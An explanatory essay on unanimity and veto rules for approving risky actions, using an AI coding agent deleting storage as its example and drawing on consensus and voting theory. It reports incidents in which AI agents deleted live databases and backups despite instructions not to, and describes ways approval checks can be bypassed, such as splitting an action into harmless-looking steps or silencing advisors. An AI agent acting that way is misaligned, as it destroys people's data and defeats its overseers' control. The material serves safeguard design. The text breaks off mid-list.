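# Unanimity and veto rules: acting only when every advisor approves

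## What does a rule that every advisor must approve do, and what does it assume?

A unanimity rule allows an action only if every party consulted approves it. People have long used such rules where a mistaken yes does far more harm than a mistaken no. In republican Rome, either of the two consuls could block the other, and an American criminal jury must be unanimous to convict. Some software now uses the same rule, and the parties that must approve may be people, programs, AI models or servers in a network.

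For example, an AI coding agent at a small company might propose permanently deleting a storage volume that looks unused. Three advisors must approve before the command runs: the engineer on duty, a second AI model from a different developer, and a short program that looks up the volume in a list of live systems.

Each of the three is an *advisor*, meaning any person, program or model whose approval someone must get before acting. Under the *unanimity rule*, the action goes ahead only if all n advisors approve. A *veto* is one advisor's power to stop the action alone, and under unanimity every advisor has one. Unanimity is the strictest *k-of-n threshold*, a rule that requires at least k approvals out of n. Here k and n are both 3. With a lower k, the action could go ahead despite an objection, but this has a drawback that needs a separate calculation.

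If the advisors let the deletion through and the volume turns out to hold customer records, that is a *wrongful approval*. If someone stops the deletion and the volume really was rubbish, that is a *wrongful block*, and the company keeps paying for storage it doesn't need. The *safe default* is whatever happens when approval fails, which here means the volume stays where it is. Calling this default "safe" assumes that it does no serious harm.

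### The three-advisor example in numbers

Suppose each advisor approves a good action 90% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent, so one advisor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If each advisor independently approves 5% of bad actions and 90% of good ones, a group of three that requires unanimity allows 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%, of bad actions. It approves 0.9³ = 0.729 of good actions, so it blocks 27.1% of them, compared with 10% for a single advisor. Going from one advisor to three therefore cuts wrongful approvals by a factor of 400 and multiplies wrongful blocks by 2.7. In general, if each of n independent advisors approves a bad action with probability b and a good one with probability g, the group allows a share bⁿ of bad actions and blocks a share 1 − gⁿ of good ones.

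This tradeoff can be worse than it sounds because the two percentages apply to different groups of proposals. If the agent makes 1,000 proposals and only 10 are bad, a single advisor lets through half a bad action on average and blocks 99 good ones. Three unanimous advisors let through 0.00125 bad actions, or about one for every 800 such batches, but 268 of the roughly 278 proposals they block are good.

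So the two extra advisors prevent half a wrongful approval but cause about 169 more wrongful blocks. Leaving aside the advisors' own time, adding them is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than about 340 times the damage of a wrongful block. Wrongly deleting a customer database is clearly that much worse than paying for another month of storage. Wrongly restarting a test server probably isn't that much worse than failing to restart it when needed, and a company that required three advisors to approve every restart would block a quarter of the good ones.

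### What the rule guarantees

That arithmetic depends on independence and on the 5% and 90% figures being right. The rule also gives a guarantee that needs neither assumption. If one advisor reliably rejects bad actions, no bad action can go ahead, because every advisor must approve it. This holds however many other advisors there are, even if they are all careless, bribed or hacked, and even if nobody knows which advisor is the reliable one.

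The guarantee holds even if different advisors catch different bad actions, as long as at least one advisor rejects each bad action. In the example, the program might catch every deletion of a live system but have nothing useful to contribute about legal duties to keep records, which the engineer knows well enough to cover.

Few advisors are perfectly reliable, so the version with probabilities matters more in practice. The group approves a bad action only if its best advisor does, so if that advisor approves 5% of bad actions, the group approves at most 5%, however the advisors' errors are related. The three advisors in the example reach 0.0125% if they err independently. If we don't know how their errors are related, we can only be sure that the rate is at most 5%. The more mistakes the advisors share, the closer the group's rate is to 5%. The share of good actions that these advisors wrongly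 block ranges from 10%, if they all block the same ones, to 30%, if no two ever block the same one.

An advisor that always answers no counts as "sound" because it rejects every bad action, but it also stops every good one. The guarantee covers only wrongful approvals, so a group that meets it may still be useless.

### Four assumptions, and how each can fail

The guarantee assumes that nobody can act without the approvals, that all the approvals concern the same action, that doing nothing is safe, and that at least one advisor is sound. A real deletion shows how easily these conditions can fail. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the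 OECD's incident monitor, gives these details and also lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), reported that the cloud provider, Railway, had restored the data, apparently in full.

**The rule assumes that nobody can act without approval.** PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. But the agent also had a working credential. Techzine, a trade publication, reported that the credential was for a limited function but gave broad permissions across the company's Railway account. The deletion needed no approval because the system that carried it out never checked for any.

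A similar incident had happened the year before. Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune, described an agent from the coding company Replit that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Much of that story comes from the agent's own answers when its user questioned it, which are poor evidence of why it acted, but the point here doesn't depend on them. An approval rule written into an agent's instructions works only as long as the agent follows its instructions, and a group of advisors is meant for the occasions when it doesn't.

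Enforcement can also cover one route and miss another. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that a deletion made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion made through its programming interface took effect at once. The agent used the programming interface. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The standard to aim for comes from NIST, the US standards institute, which tells organisations in its catalogue of security controls to "enforce dual authorization" for commands they select. Dual authorisation is unanimity with n = 2, which on the figures above allows 0.25% of bad actions and blocks 19% of good ones. The mechanism NIST describes requires both approvals before the command can execute.

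**The approvals concern the same action.** Three approvals are worth little if the engineer approved deleting a test copy, the model approved a command and the program checked a volume whose contents have since changed. In the PocketOS incident, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the system, when it deleted live data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Railway's Abdelwahab, shows the command. It was one web request with an access token and an order to delete a volume, identified by a string of letters and digits. An advisor who saw only that request could not have told whether the volume held rehearsal or live data, or known that the backups would be deleted too.

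The remedy is to tie each approval to the exact command, the exact target and a short period of time, and to void all approvals if anything changes. Even then, an agent can split a bad action into steps that each look harmless, and every advisor may reasonably approve each step. For example, advisors may approve deleting the backups because the database still exists, then approve deleting the database because they believe there are backups.

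A unanimity rule assumes that doing nothing is safe. In its control on dual approval, NIST advises organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. The same problem can arise with deleting files. If a disk is an hour from full and the whole service stops when it fills, leaving old files in place is the dangerous choice, and any advisor can cause an outage by vetoing the deletion. Limiting that kind of harm is a hard problem in itself.

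A unanimity rule can also protect the wrong default. Suppose the company automatically erases any volume that has sat idle for thirty days unless someone cancels the erasure. If cancelling needs unanimous approval, any one advisor can let the data be erased by withholding approval. Unanimity favours whatever happens when the advisors don't all agree, which may not be the cautious outcome, so whoever decides which option counts as "the action" has a lot of influence over the result. Railway's 48-hour delay reduces the need for a safe default, because a wrongful approval can be reversed for two days.

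**The rule assumes at least one advisor is sound.** The guarantee doesn't require independent advisors, but at least one must reject the bad action, and they can all miss it for ordinary reasons. If all three read a summary that the agent wrote, any error in it reaches all three. If the second model and the agent share training data, they may share a blind spot, and three advisors can then be little better than one. Advisors can also collude, which is why NIST suggests rotating the duty among different people. For deleting backups, NIST calls for two qualified people who have the skill to judge whether the deletion fits the organisation's policies. A second approver who cannot understand the command adds very little protection and occasionally blocks a legitimate action.

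### Refusing, abstaining and not answering

Up to this point every advisor has answered yes or no. Real advisors may also be absent, crash, or reply that the question is outside their competence. Unanimity rules differ on whether a missing answer blocks action. Read literally, a rule that every advisor must approve does block it, since someone who has not answered has not approved, but the best-known unanimity rule can allow action anyway.

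Article 27 of the United Nations Charter requires non-procedural Security Council decisions to have nine affirmative votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". On a plain reading, all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must vote in favour. In 1970 the Council adopted a resolution asking the International Court of Justice about South Africa's presence in Namibia. South Africa objected that the resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the Court rejected the objection because the Council's presidents and members had consistently treated voluntary abstention as not preventing adoption over a long period. Absence does not count as a veto either. To stop a resolution, the Court wrote, "a permanent member has only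 to cast a negative vote".

In practice, the Council requires only that no permanent member object. This is weaker than requiring every permanent member to approve, and states find the difference useful because a government can withhold its support without blocking the decision. Amending the Charter, however, requires all five permanent members to ratify the change. Ratification offers no way to abstain, so a government that does nothing blocks the amendment.

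In the deletion case, if every advisor must approve, a bad action is blocked as long as the sound advisor does not approve it. If the rule only requires that no advisor objects, the sound advisor has to object in time, and an attacker who can knock that advisor offline removes the protection without having to fool anyone. With all three advisors offline, the deletion would go ahead with no approvals. The Council prevents that extreme by requiring at least nine affirmative votes. If all five permanent members abstained, nine of the ten elected members would still have to vote in favour.

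Suppose each advisor in the example fails to answer 5% of the time, whatever the proposal, and otherwise behaves as before. If silence counts as refusal, the group allows 0.011% of bad actions and blocks 37.5% of good ones. If silence counts as consent, it blocks only 25.9% of good actions but allows 0.093% of bad ones, more than eight times as many. These figures assume that advisors fall silent at random. An adversary would choose when to silence them, which is a strong reason to count silence as refusal for any irreversible action. An explicit abstention gives the company more information than silence does. If an advisor replies that a question about record-keeping law is outside its competence, the company can send the question to someone who knows the law before anything runs.

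## Why does resisting bad approvals make a group easier to block?

If silence counts as refusal, an attacker can't get a deletion approved by knocking advisors offline, but can block every deletion by knocking out just one. Requiring more approvals always makes bad approvals harder to get and the group easier to block. Researchers in distributed computing, which studies how groups of computers work together when some fail, have worked out exactly how much easier a group becomes to block as it guards better against bad approvals. Their results come from counting members, so they apply to servers, people and language models voting on a text.

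### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of statement that a programmer might want to prove. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, such as a program stopping with a wrong answer. A *liveness* property states that something must happen, such as a program eventually stopping. Today people usually say that safety means nothing bad ever happens and liveness means something good eventually happens.

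In the deletion example, safety means that the company never deletes a volume holding customer records, and liveness means that it eventually deletes every rubbish volume. A group that refuses every deletion satisfies safety but not liveness.

A safety failure happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, but a liveness failure has no such moment, because a volume that is still there today may be deleted tomorrow. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines liveness and proves that every property of a program's behaviour is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A requirement such as "delete all the rubbish and nothing else" can therefore be split into a part that forbids something and a part that demands something.

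A requirement with a deadline, such as "every rubbish volume is removed within 30 days", is a safety property, because on day 31 anyone can see whether it has failed. Liveness requires only that something happens eventually, so a group that takes three years to approve restarting a server still satisfies it. Most organisations want a much stronger guarantee.

There is a good argument for giving up liveness, the ability to keep acting, before safety. In *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) point out that a stalled payment system can recover once someone removes the faulty servers, whereas a single inconsistency breaks safety. For large payments, they add, losing business during an outage may do less harm than letting someone spend the same money twice. The unanimity rule relies on the same reasoning.

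### The bound for approving one action

A faulty advisor can do harm by approving a bad action or by withholding approval from a good one. In computing, a participant that may behave in any way, including maliciously, is called *Byzantine*, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. *Secret Quorums*, by Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi, gives an example of each harm in a payment network, where a Byzantine server may approve a payment that the payer can't afford, or may not respond.

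Suppose that n advisors vote on an action, that k approvals let it through, and that doing nothing is safe. Assume for now that sound advisors approve every good action and reject every bad one. Call a faulty advisor who approves a bad action a *false approver*, and one who withholds approval from a good action a *blocker*. Let S be the largest number of false approvers the group can withstand, and L the largest number of blockers it can withstand.

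A bad action gets approvals only from the S false approvers, so the group stops it if k, the number of approvals required, is greater than S. A good action gets approvals from all n advisors except the L blockers, so it goes ahead if k is at most n − L. Some k meets both conditions only if S + L < n, which is the single-action bound.

For a group of four, the possible thresholds give these figures:

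| Threshold | False approvers the group withstands | Blockers the group withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 |

If a group acts only when at least k of its n advisors approve, an attacker needs k faulty advisors to force a bad action through and n − k + 1 to block a good one. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each additional faulty advisor needed to force a bad action means one fewer is needed to block a good one.

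Unanimity is the extreme case. The "3" in its row means that the group rejects a bad proposal even if three of its four advisors wrongly approve it, because one sound advisor is enough to stop it. The "0" means that any single advisor can block a good proposal. With a fifth advisor, a unanimous group withstands four false approvers but still no blockers, while a 3-of-5 rule withstands two false approvers or two blockers.

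### The bound for conflicting actions

The single-action bound is too generous when two proposals are each acceptable alone but disastrous together. Suppose a company keeps a database and a full backup, and could safely lose either one. An agent sends separate requests to delete each at the same moment, and the requests reach different advisors. Under a 2-of-4 rule, two advisors approve deleting the backup because the database exists, while the other two approve deleting the database because the backup exists. The company loses both copies of its data, although all four advisors judged correctly on what they knew.

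With a 3-of-4 rule, any two groups of three advisors share at least two members. A sound advisor who has approved one deletion will refuse the other, so both deletions go through only if every shared member is faulty. The group can therefore withstand one faulty advisor, down from two when it had only one action to consider.

Perion and colleagues describe a dishonest customer of a payment network who tries to overspend through two payments. The network prevents this by requiring each payment to have approval from a *quorum*, a set of participants large enough to decide for the group. Any two quorums must share at least one correct server, which won't approve both payments.

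The general bound takes four steps, with q as the size of a quorum:

1. Two quorums have 2q places between them, and only n members exist to fill those places, so at least 2q − n members belong to both.
2. At least one shared member must be sound, so 2q − n must be greater than S.
3. The group must still reach a quorum when L members block, so q can be at most n − L.
4. Putting the largest possible quorum, n − L, into step 2 gives 2(n − L) − n > S, which simplifies to S + 2L < n.

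Blockers count double because tolerating one more means lowering the quorum by one, which shrinks the minimum overlap between two quorums by two. To withstand f faulty members, whether they block or give bad approvals, a group of n members needs 3f < n, so the smallest such group has 3f + 1 members and quorums of 2f + 1. For one faulty member, that means four members and quorums of three.

This bound applies to *consensus*, the problem of getting a group to settle on one answer and keep to it. The derivation covers groups that decide by quorum, but the bound holds for other procedures too. Neu and colleagues cite the same limit as a classic impossibility result for networks where messages may be delayed for a long time before the network settles down. Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus*, proved a condition of the same form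 for networks with no limit on delay.

A k-of-n rule withstands k − 1 faulty advisors on a single action and 2k − n − 1 when two actions conflict. The difference is n − k, so only unanimity withstands as many faulty advisors in both cases. If every advisor must approve each of two conflicting deletions, one sound advisor who remembers approving the first can stop the second. An advisor who keeps no record of earlier approvals, such as an AI model that sees each request afresh, doesn't provide this protection.

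A group that doesn't require unanimity can avoid the consensus bound if something else orders the proposals. For example, the system that carries out deletions could handle one at a time and void all outstanding approvals after each. The single-action bound is then enough, but the company depends on that system working correctly.

*Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to make a blockchain, a record of transactions that many servers keep jointly, more efficient. One group of servers orders all the transactions and must meet the consensus bound. The other groups, called shards, only store and carry out transactions that have already been ordered, so they need to meet only the single-action bound. Zhang and colleagues compared this design with Gearbox, an earlier one in which every shard must meet the consensus bound.

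They compared the two designs with shards of 72 servers that stay safe even if 57% are faulty. Such a shard can tolerate just under 21.5% blockers under the consensus bound and just under 43% under the single-action bound. If a quarter of all servers are faulty, a randomly chosen shard will usually have more than 21.5% faulty members but almost never more than 43%. By their calculation, a new Gearbox shard can make progress only 34% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a shard in their own design.

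### What the impossibility result means, and how waiting helps

These bounds assume that a group can't wait for everyone to answer. A silent member may have crashed or only be slow, and the others can't tell which.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's 1985 impossibility result concerns the extreme case, an *asynchronous* network, where a message may take any length of time to arrive. According to *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016), the result is that a fault-tolerant consensus algorithm cannot ensure both safety and liveness in such a network.

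This result applies only to deterministic procedures, which make no random choices. With random choices, consensus is possible in an asynchronous network. According to *Granular Synchrony* (2024), it can withstand Byzantine faults in just under a third of the members, the same share as in a network where message delays eventually become bounded.

The result also doesn't force anyone to accept bad outcomes. *Liveness and Latency of Byzantine State-Machine Replication (Extended Version)* (2022) describes the common solution of guaranteeing safety at all times, but liveness only while messages arrive within a fixed delay. When messages take longer, the group may stop making decisions but remains safe.

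The result also doesn't apply to advisors voting on one action with a safe default, since they have no rival proposals to choose between. If the panel gets stuck, it is because an approval is missing. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that their shards need neither random choices nor assumptions about delays, because they don't run consensus.

The problem is easier when message delays have a reliable limit. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) describes a procedure for users who believe that every message arrives within some maximum time. Such a user accepts a result only after a quorum of servers report that twice that time has passed without a sign of a conflicting proposal. If a sound server had voted for a conflicting proposal, they would have heard by then. Two quorums therefore no longer need to share a sound member, so the single-action bound applies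 again and the group can withstand Byzantine faults in just under half its members.

A company could copy this by announcing every approved deletion to all its advisors and waiting two days before carrying it out. But safety would then depend on the time limit being right. If an advisor is on holiday for a week, the two deletions from the earlier example could both go through.

In *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Momose and Ren (2021) reduce that risk by setting four limits on faulty servers instead of one, for safety and for liveness, each with and without reliable timing. One of their protocols stays safe with up to two-thirds of the servers faulty when messages arrive on time, and it tolerates up to a third in the other three cases. It therefore does at least as well as a standard protocol even when messages are late, and better on safety when they arrive on time.

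### Members who want only one kind of failure

The bounds so far assume that a faulty member might either help approve a bad result or block a good one. Malkhi and colleagues argue that many attackers want only the first. Someone who spends the same money twice makes a profit, but someone who freezes the payment system usually gains nothing and may lose the fees that its servers earn. They call a server *alive-but-corrupt* if it will do anything to get a bad result through but, when it can't, helps keep the system running.

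The Flexible BFT protocol (for "Byzantine fault tolerance") uses two sizes of quorum. Once a share q_r of the servers has voted for a value, servers commit to it and refuse to vote for anything that conflicts with it. Each user chooses a second share, q_c, at least as large as q_r, and treats a value as final only after that share of servers has voted for it. A quorum of one size overlaps with a quorum of the other in at least q_r + q_c − 1 of the servers, so the total share of faulty servers must stay below q_r + q_c − 1. Only Byzantine servers try to block, so only their share must be at most 1 − q_c.

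With q_r at 0.7 and q_c at 0.8, faulty servers must make up less than half of the total and Byzantine servers at most a fifth. Malkhi and colleagues give the example of 0.2 Byzantine plus 0.3 alive-but-corrupt, but that adds up to exactly half, and their own condition requires less. In a network of 100 servers, quorums of 70 and 80 share at least 50 members, so the network can withstand 49 faulty servers, with up to 20 of them Byzantine and the rest alive-but-corrupt. An ordinary protocol for a network of that size withstands at most 33 faulty servers of any kind.

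Panels of advisors often include members who err in only one direction. A reviewer who approves everything never blocks a good action, so a higher threshold guards against such reviewers without making them an obstacle. However, it also makes it easier for advisors who are absent, overcautious or deliberately obstructive to block good actions.

The assumption that attackers don't want to block can fail, because someone who can freeze a company's operations can demand payment to unfreeze them. Malkhi and colleagues leave the incentives of alive-but-corrupt servers as an open question. Their proof of liveness also assumes that every user has chosen a correct threshold, because their model doesn't specify what these servers would do after cheating someone.

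Flexible BFT also lets users of the same network choose different thresholds. Malkhi and colleagues suggest that a user might expect more servers to collude over a $1 million payment than over a $5 one, and so wait for more votes on the larger payment. For each additional vote they require, users can withstand one more faulty server in total but one fewer Byzantine server.

Even a user who waits for every server doesn't get the full protection of unanimity, because the smaller server quorum limits the overlap. With q_r at 0.7, that user is safe only while fewer than 70% of the servers are faulty. Neu and colleagues removed this limit by adding another round of voting, in which a sound server commits to one history and never votes for a conflicting one. Only the users' own quorums then have to overlap, so a user who waits for every server is protected as long as at least one server is sound.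 Because that user is following the unanimity rule, one silent server is enough to keep them waiting.

They adapted the method to Ethereum, a large public blockchain. As of June 2023, they note, a single organisation, Lido, controlled more than a third of Ethereum's servers, more than the standard rule can withstand if they all fail together. With the new method, confirming a transaction took about 4.25 minutes longer on average at the same level of safety, and a much higher level of safety added only modestly to the delay. Users could adopt the method without any change to Ethereum. Ethereum also deals with blockers itself, by gradually reducing the voting weight of servers that stay silent when the network stalls.

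### Replacing fault counts with probabilities

The bounds say how many faults a group can withstand but not how likely that number is. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, argue that designers should start from each server's chance of failing. They calculated how often a standard Byzantine-fault-tolerant protocol called PBFT would stay safe and live if each server independently had a 1% chance of being faulty:

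| Servers | Quorum | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 6 | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

The rows for four and five servers show the tradeoff most clearly. Both systems keep safety and liveness with one faulty server, so counting tolerated faults misses the benefit of the fifth server. Quorums of four out of five share at least three members, so breaking safety takes three faulty servers instead of two. Frank and colleagues estimate that this makes the system 42 to 60 times safer. Liveness gets worse by a factor of only 1.67, because two faulty servers can still block the group and there are now five that might fail. The five-server system is even safer than the seven-server one, which costs 40% more to run.

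Setting the threshold by the maximum number of faulty servers can also require far more approvals than a group needs. If up to 33 of a network's 100 servers might be faulty, it takes 34 to be certain of including a sound one. But if each server has a 1% chance of being faulty, five servers picked at random have a 99.99999999% chance of including at least one sound server.

Frank and colleagues also cite figures suggesting that servers stop working far more often than they give wrong answers. About 4% of servers fail in an ordinary way each year, while around 0.01% of processors at Google silently compute wrong results. If each of four servers has a 4% chance of breaking down during a year and nobody repairs them, a unanimity rule has about a 15% chance of getting stuck that year, compared with about 0.9% for a 3-of-4 rule. For machines that mostly fail by stopping, unanimity makes getting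 stuck much more likely in order to prevent a rare problem, which makes sense only if that problem is very bad or repairs are quick.

All of these probabilities assume that servers fail independently. Frank and colleagues say that real ones often don't, because software updates, shared hardware and newly discovered security holes can bring down many machines at once, and they call modelling such failures an open problem. If each server's 1% chance of a fault comes entirely from one flaw that all five share, the chance that at least one is sound falls from 99.99999999% to 99%.

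## How many approvals out of n should an action need?

Counting faults shows how many bad advisors a threshold can tolerate. But most advisors are neither perfect nor hostile, and choosing a threshold for them means considering how often they err and how much harm each kind of error does. In the deletion example, the engineer, the AI model and the program each approve 90% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

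Suppose the company lets a deletion go ahead once any two of the three advisors approve. Exactly two advisors approve a bad action 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125% of the time, and all three do 0.0125% of the time, so 0.725% of bad actions pass. The same calculation for good actions shows that 2.8% are blocked. Compared with unanimity, the 2-of-3 rule allows 58 times as many bad actions and blocks about a tenth as many good ones. It also allows fewer bad actions and blocks fewer good ones than a single advisor would, whereas unanimity blocks more good ones.

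Now suppose someone has compromised one of the three, so that it approves everything or rejects everything, while the other two behave as before.

| Third advisor | Rule | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| Honest | 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| Always approves | 3 of 3 | 0.25% | 19% |
| Always approves | 2 of 3 | 9.75% | 1% |
| Always rejects | 3 of 3 | 0% | 100% |
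| Always rejects | 2 of 3 | 0.25% | 19% |

If one of three advisors always approves, a 2-of-3 rule allows a bad action whenever either of the two honest advisors mistakenly approves it. The rule then allows 9.75% of bad actions, nearly twice as many as one honest advisor would alone. Unanimity allows far fewer. But if one advisor always rejects, unanimity blocks every action, while the 2-of-3 rule still allows actions that both other advisors approve.

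### Weighing the votes against the stakes

Suppose the company gains G when a good action goes ahead and loses L when a bad one does, both compared with doing nothing. Once the votes are in, the expected gain from acting is G times the probability that the action is good, and the expected loss is L times the probability that it is bad. The company should act if the expected gain is larger, which is true when the odds that the action is good exceed L/G.

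Bayes' rule gives those odds. They equal the odds before anyone voted, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio* of the votes, which is how much more often good actions get those votes than bad ones do. Suppose 90% of proposals are good, so the odds start at 9 to 1. An approval multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18. A rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.95, which is the same as dividing by 9.5. Because the advisors err independently, the company can multiply these factors together:

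| Approvals out of 3 | Odds that the action is good |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52,488 to 1 |
| 2 | 307 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 95 |

The best threshold depends on how L/G, the loss from a bad action divided by the gain from a good one, compares with these odds. If L/G is below about 1.8, one approval is enough. Between about 1.8 and 307, the company needs two approvals, so it should use the 2-of-3 rule. Between about 307 and 52,488, it should require all three. Above 52,488, it shouldn't act even when everyone approves, because three approvals from advisors this fallible still leave too much risk.

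For example, if deleting a useless volume saves $20, two approvals out of three justify the deletion when a mistake would cost up to about $6,100. Three approvals justify it when a mistake would cost up to about $1.05 million. For a volume that might hold records worth $5 million, the company needs better advisors, more of them, or a way to undo the deletion.

These limits depend on the share of proposals that are bad. If only 1% are bad, as in the original batch of 1,000 proposals, the odds that a proposal is good start at 99 to 1 and every limit is 11 times higher, so unanimity becomes the best rule only when L/G is above about 3,400. The earlier calculation gave a break-even point of about 340 for three unanimous advisors, but it compared them with a single advisor. A company that already has three advisors can also use the 2-of-3 rule, which is a much stronger alternative than a single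 advisor.

The limits also depend on error rates that the company may know poorly. If the advisors approve 10% of bad actions instead of 5%, unanimity is best from 81 to 6,561 instead of from 307 to 52,488. A company with few bad actions on record may be unable to tell these rates apart, because one mistaken approval in a test with twenty bad actions is consistent with either.

The same calculation can include the risk of a compromised advisor. If each advisor has an independent 1% chance of being compromised so that it approves everything, its rate of approving bad actions rises from 5% to 5.95%, and unanimity becomes the best rule once L/G reaches about 217. If compromised advisors reject everything instead, unanimity becomes the best rule only at about 334. The risks are not independent if an attacker can compromise several advisors at once, or if ordinary mistakes have a shared cause.

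### Larger panels and approval chains

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived the same condition for firms that choose investment projects. They treated a committee as a k-of-n rule and compared it with two other kinds of organisation. In a *hierarchy*, each level in turn must approve a project, so the projects accepted are the same as under a unanimity rule. In a *polyarchy*, any unit can accept a project by itself, and a rejected project moves on to another unit, so the result is the same as under a 1-of-n rule.

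They proved that the best threshold rises as bad projects become more common or lose more money. They also showed that a group should require more than a majority if accepting a random project would lose money on average and each member is more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. The deletion advisors don't meet the second condition, because they reject 10% of good actions and approve only 5% of bad ones. Their caution is a reason to require fewer approvals, while a large loss from mistakes is a reason to require more. These conditions don't settle such cases, so the company has to do the full calculation.

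As a panel grows, the best threshold grows too, but by less than one approval for each new advisor. Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, gives a formula for it. Taking logarithms of the odds turns the multiplication into addition, and solving for k gives a straight line in n. For the deletion advisors, with 90% of proposals good and a loss 1,000 times the gain, the best k is 0.438n + 0.916, rounded up. That gives these rules:

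| Advisors | Best rule | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

The 4-of-5 rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than requiring unanimity from three advisors. A company that can get five independent opinions therefore has little reason to use three advisors with a veto each.

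Adding members while keeping unanimity eventually blocks almost every action. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee's decisions become perfect as it grows without limit, provided the required share of approvals lies between the rate at which members approve bad projects and the rate at which they approve good ones. For the deletion advisors, any fixed share between 5% and 90% would work, but unanimity requires 100%. With a loss 1,000 times the gain, the best unanimous panel of these advisors has three members, and adding a fourth would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded about 5,500 times the gain.

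Gathering opinions also takes effort, which is why Sah and Stiglitz don't recommend very large committees. Asking advisors one at a time saves effort because the company can stop once the outcome is certain. Under unanimity it stops at the first rejection, so a bad action needs 1.05 opinions on average and a good one needs 2.71. A 2-of-3 rule needs a third opinion only if the first two advisors disagree, so it averages 2.10 opinions for a bad action and 2.18 for a good one. If 90% of proposals are good, the 2-of-3 rule needs fewer opinions per proposal than unanimity (2.17 against 2.54). Asking one at a time is slower than asking everyone at once, which matters when a good action loses value with delay.

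If each opinion has a cost, the number of opinions doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Koh (2005) showed in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that the best procedure uses an upper and a lower limit for the probability that a project is good. After each opinion, the organisation accepts the project if the probability is above the upper limit, rejects it if the probability is below the lower one, and otherwise asks someone else. The limits move closer together as opinions accumulate, and they start closer together if opinions are expensive. Strict approval chains are the best design only for particular combinations of the quality of the project pool and the skill of the people judging it, and small changes in either can make another design better.

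### When advisors can change their standards or differ in skill

Koh's 2004 paper is much more favourable to unanimity. In its model, each advisor sees a score for the project and approves if the score is above a cutoff. The organisation can choose the cutoff as well as k and n. Koh concludes that if extra advisors cost money, the best design is always either unanimity, when the pool of projects is poor, or a 1-of-n rule, when it is good.

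The idea behind this is sensible, because three advisors who must all agree can each be more lenient, so they block fewer good actions. But Koh's argument also implies that organisations of different sizes do equally well if each uses the best cutoff, before counting the cost of the advisors. This is hard to reconcile with Sah and Stiglitz's point that a large enough committee makes almost no mistakes.

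More lenient deletion advisors would block fewer good actions under unanimity, but a calculation suggests that unanimity still wouldn't be the best rule. Suppose the scores of good and bad actions follow two bell curves of equal width, and the original cutoff gives the 90% and 5% rates. If three unanimous advisors relax their cutoffs until they block only 2.8% of good actions, the same share as the 2-of-3 rule with the original cutoffs, they allow about 2.2% of bad ones. The 2-of-3 rule allows 0.725%. People may also change their standards without being told to when each of them holds a veto, so error rates measured under one rule may not apply under another.

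Real advisors also differ in skill. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) deals with groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right answer. In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the best rule for a fixed-size committee in a more general setting that covers several earlier results. Koh, who built on their work, describes the result as a supermajority rule, which can require more than half of the votes.

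For advisors of unequal skill, the odds calculation still works, but counting heads is no longer enough. Suppose the program improves, so that it approves 99% of good deletions and only 1% of bad ones, while the engineer and the AI model stay as they were. The program's approval now multiplies the odds by 99 and its rejection divides them by 99. With 90% of proposals good, these are the odds after each combination of two approvals and one rejection:

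- If the program and one other advisor approve, the odds that the action is good are about 1,690 to 1.
- If the engineer and the model approve but the program rejects, the odds are about 29 to 1.

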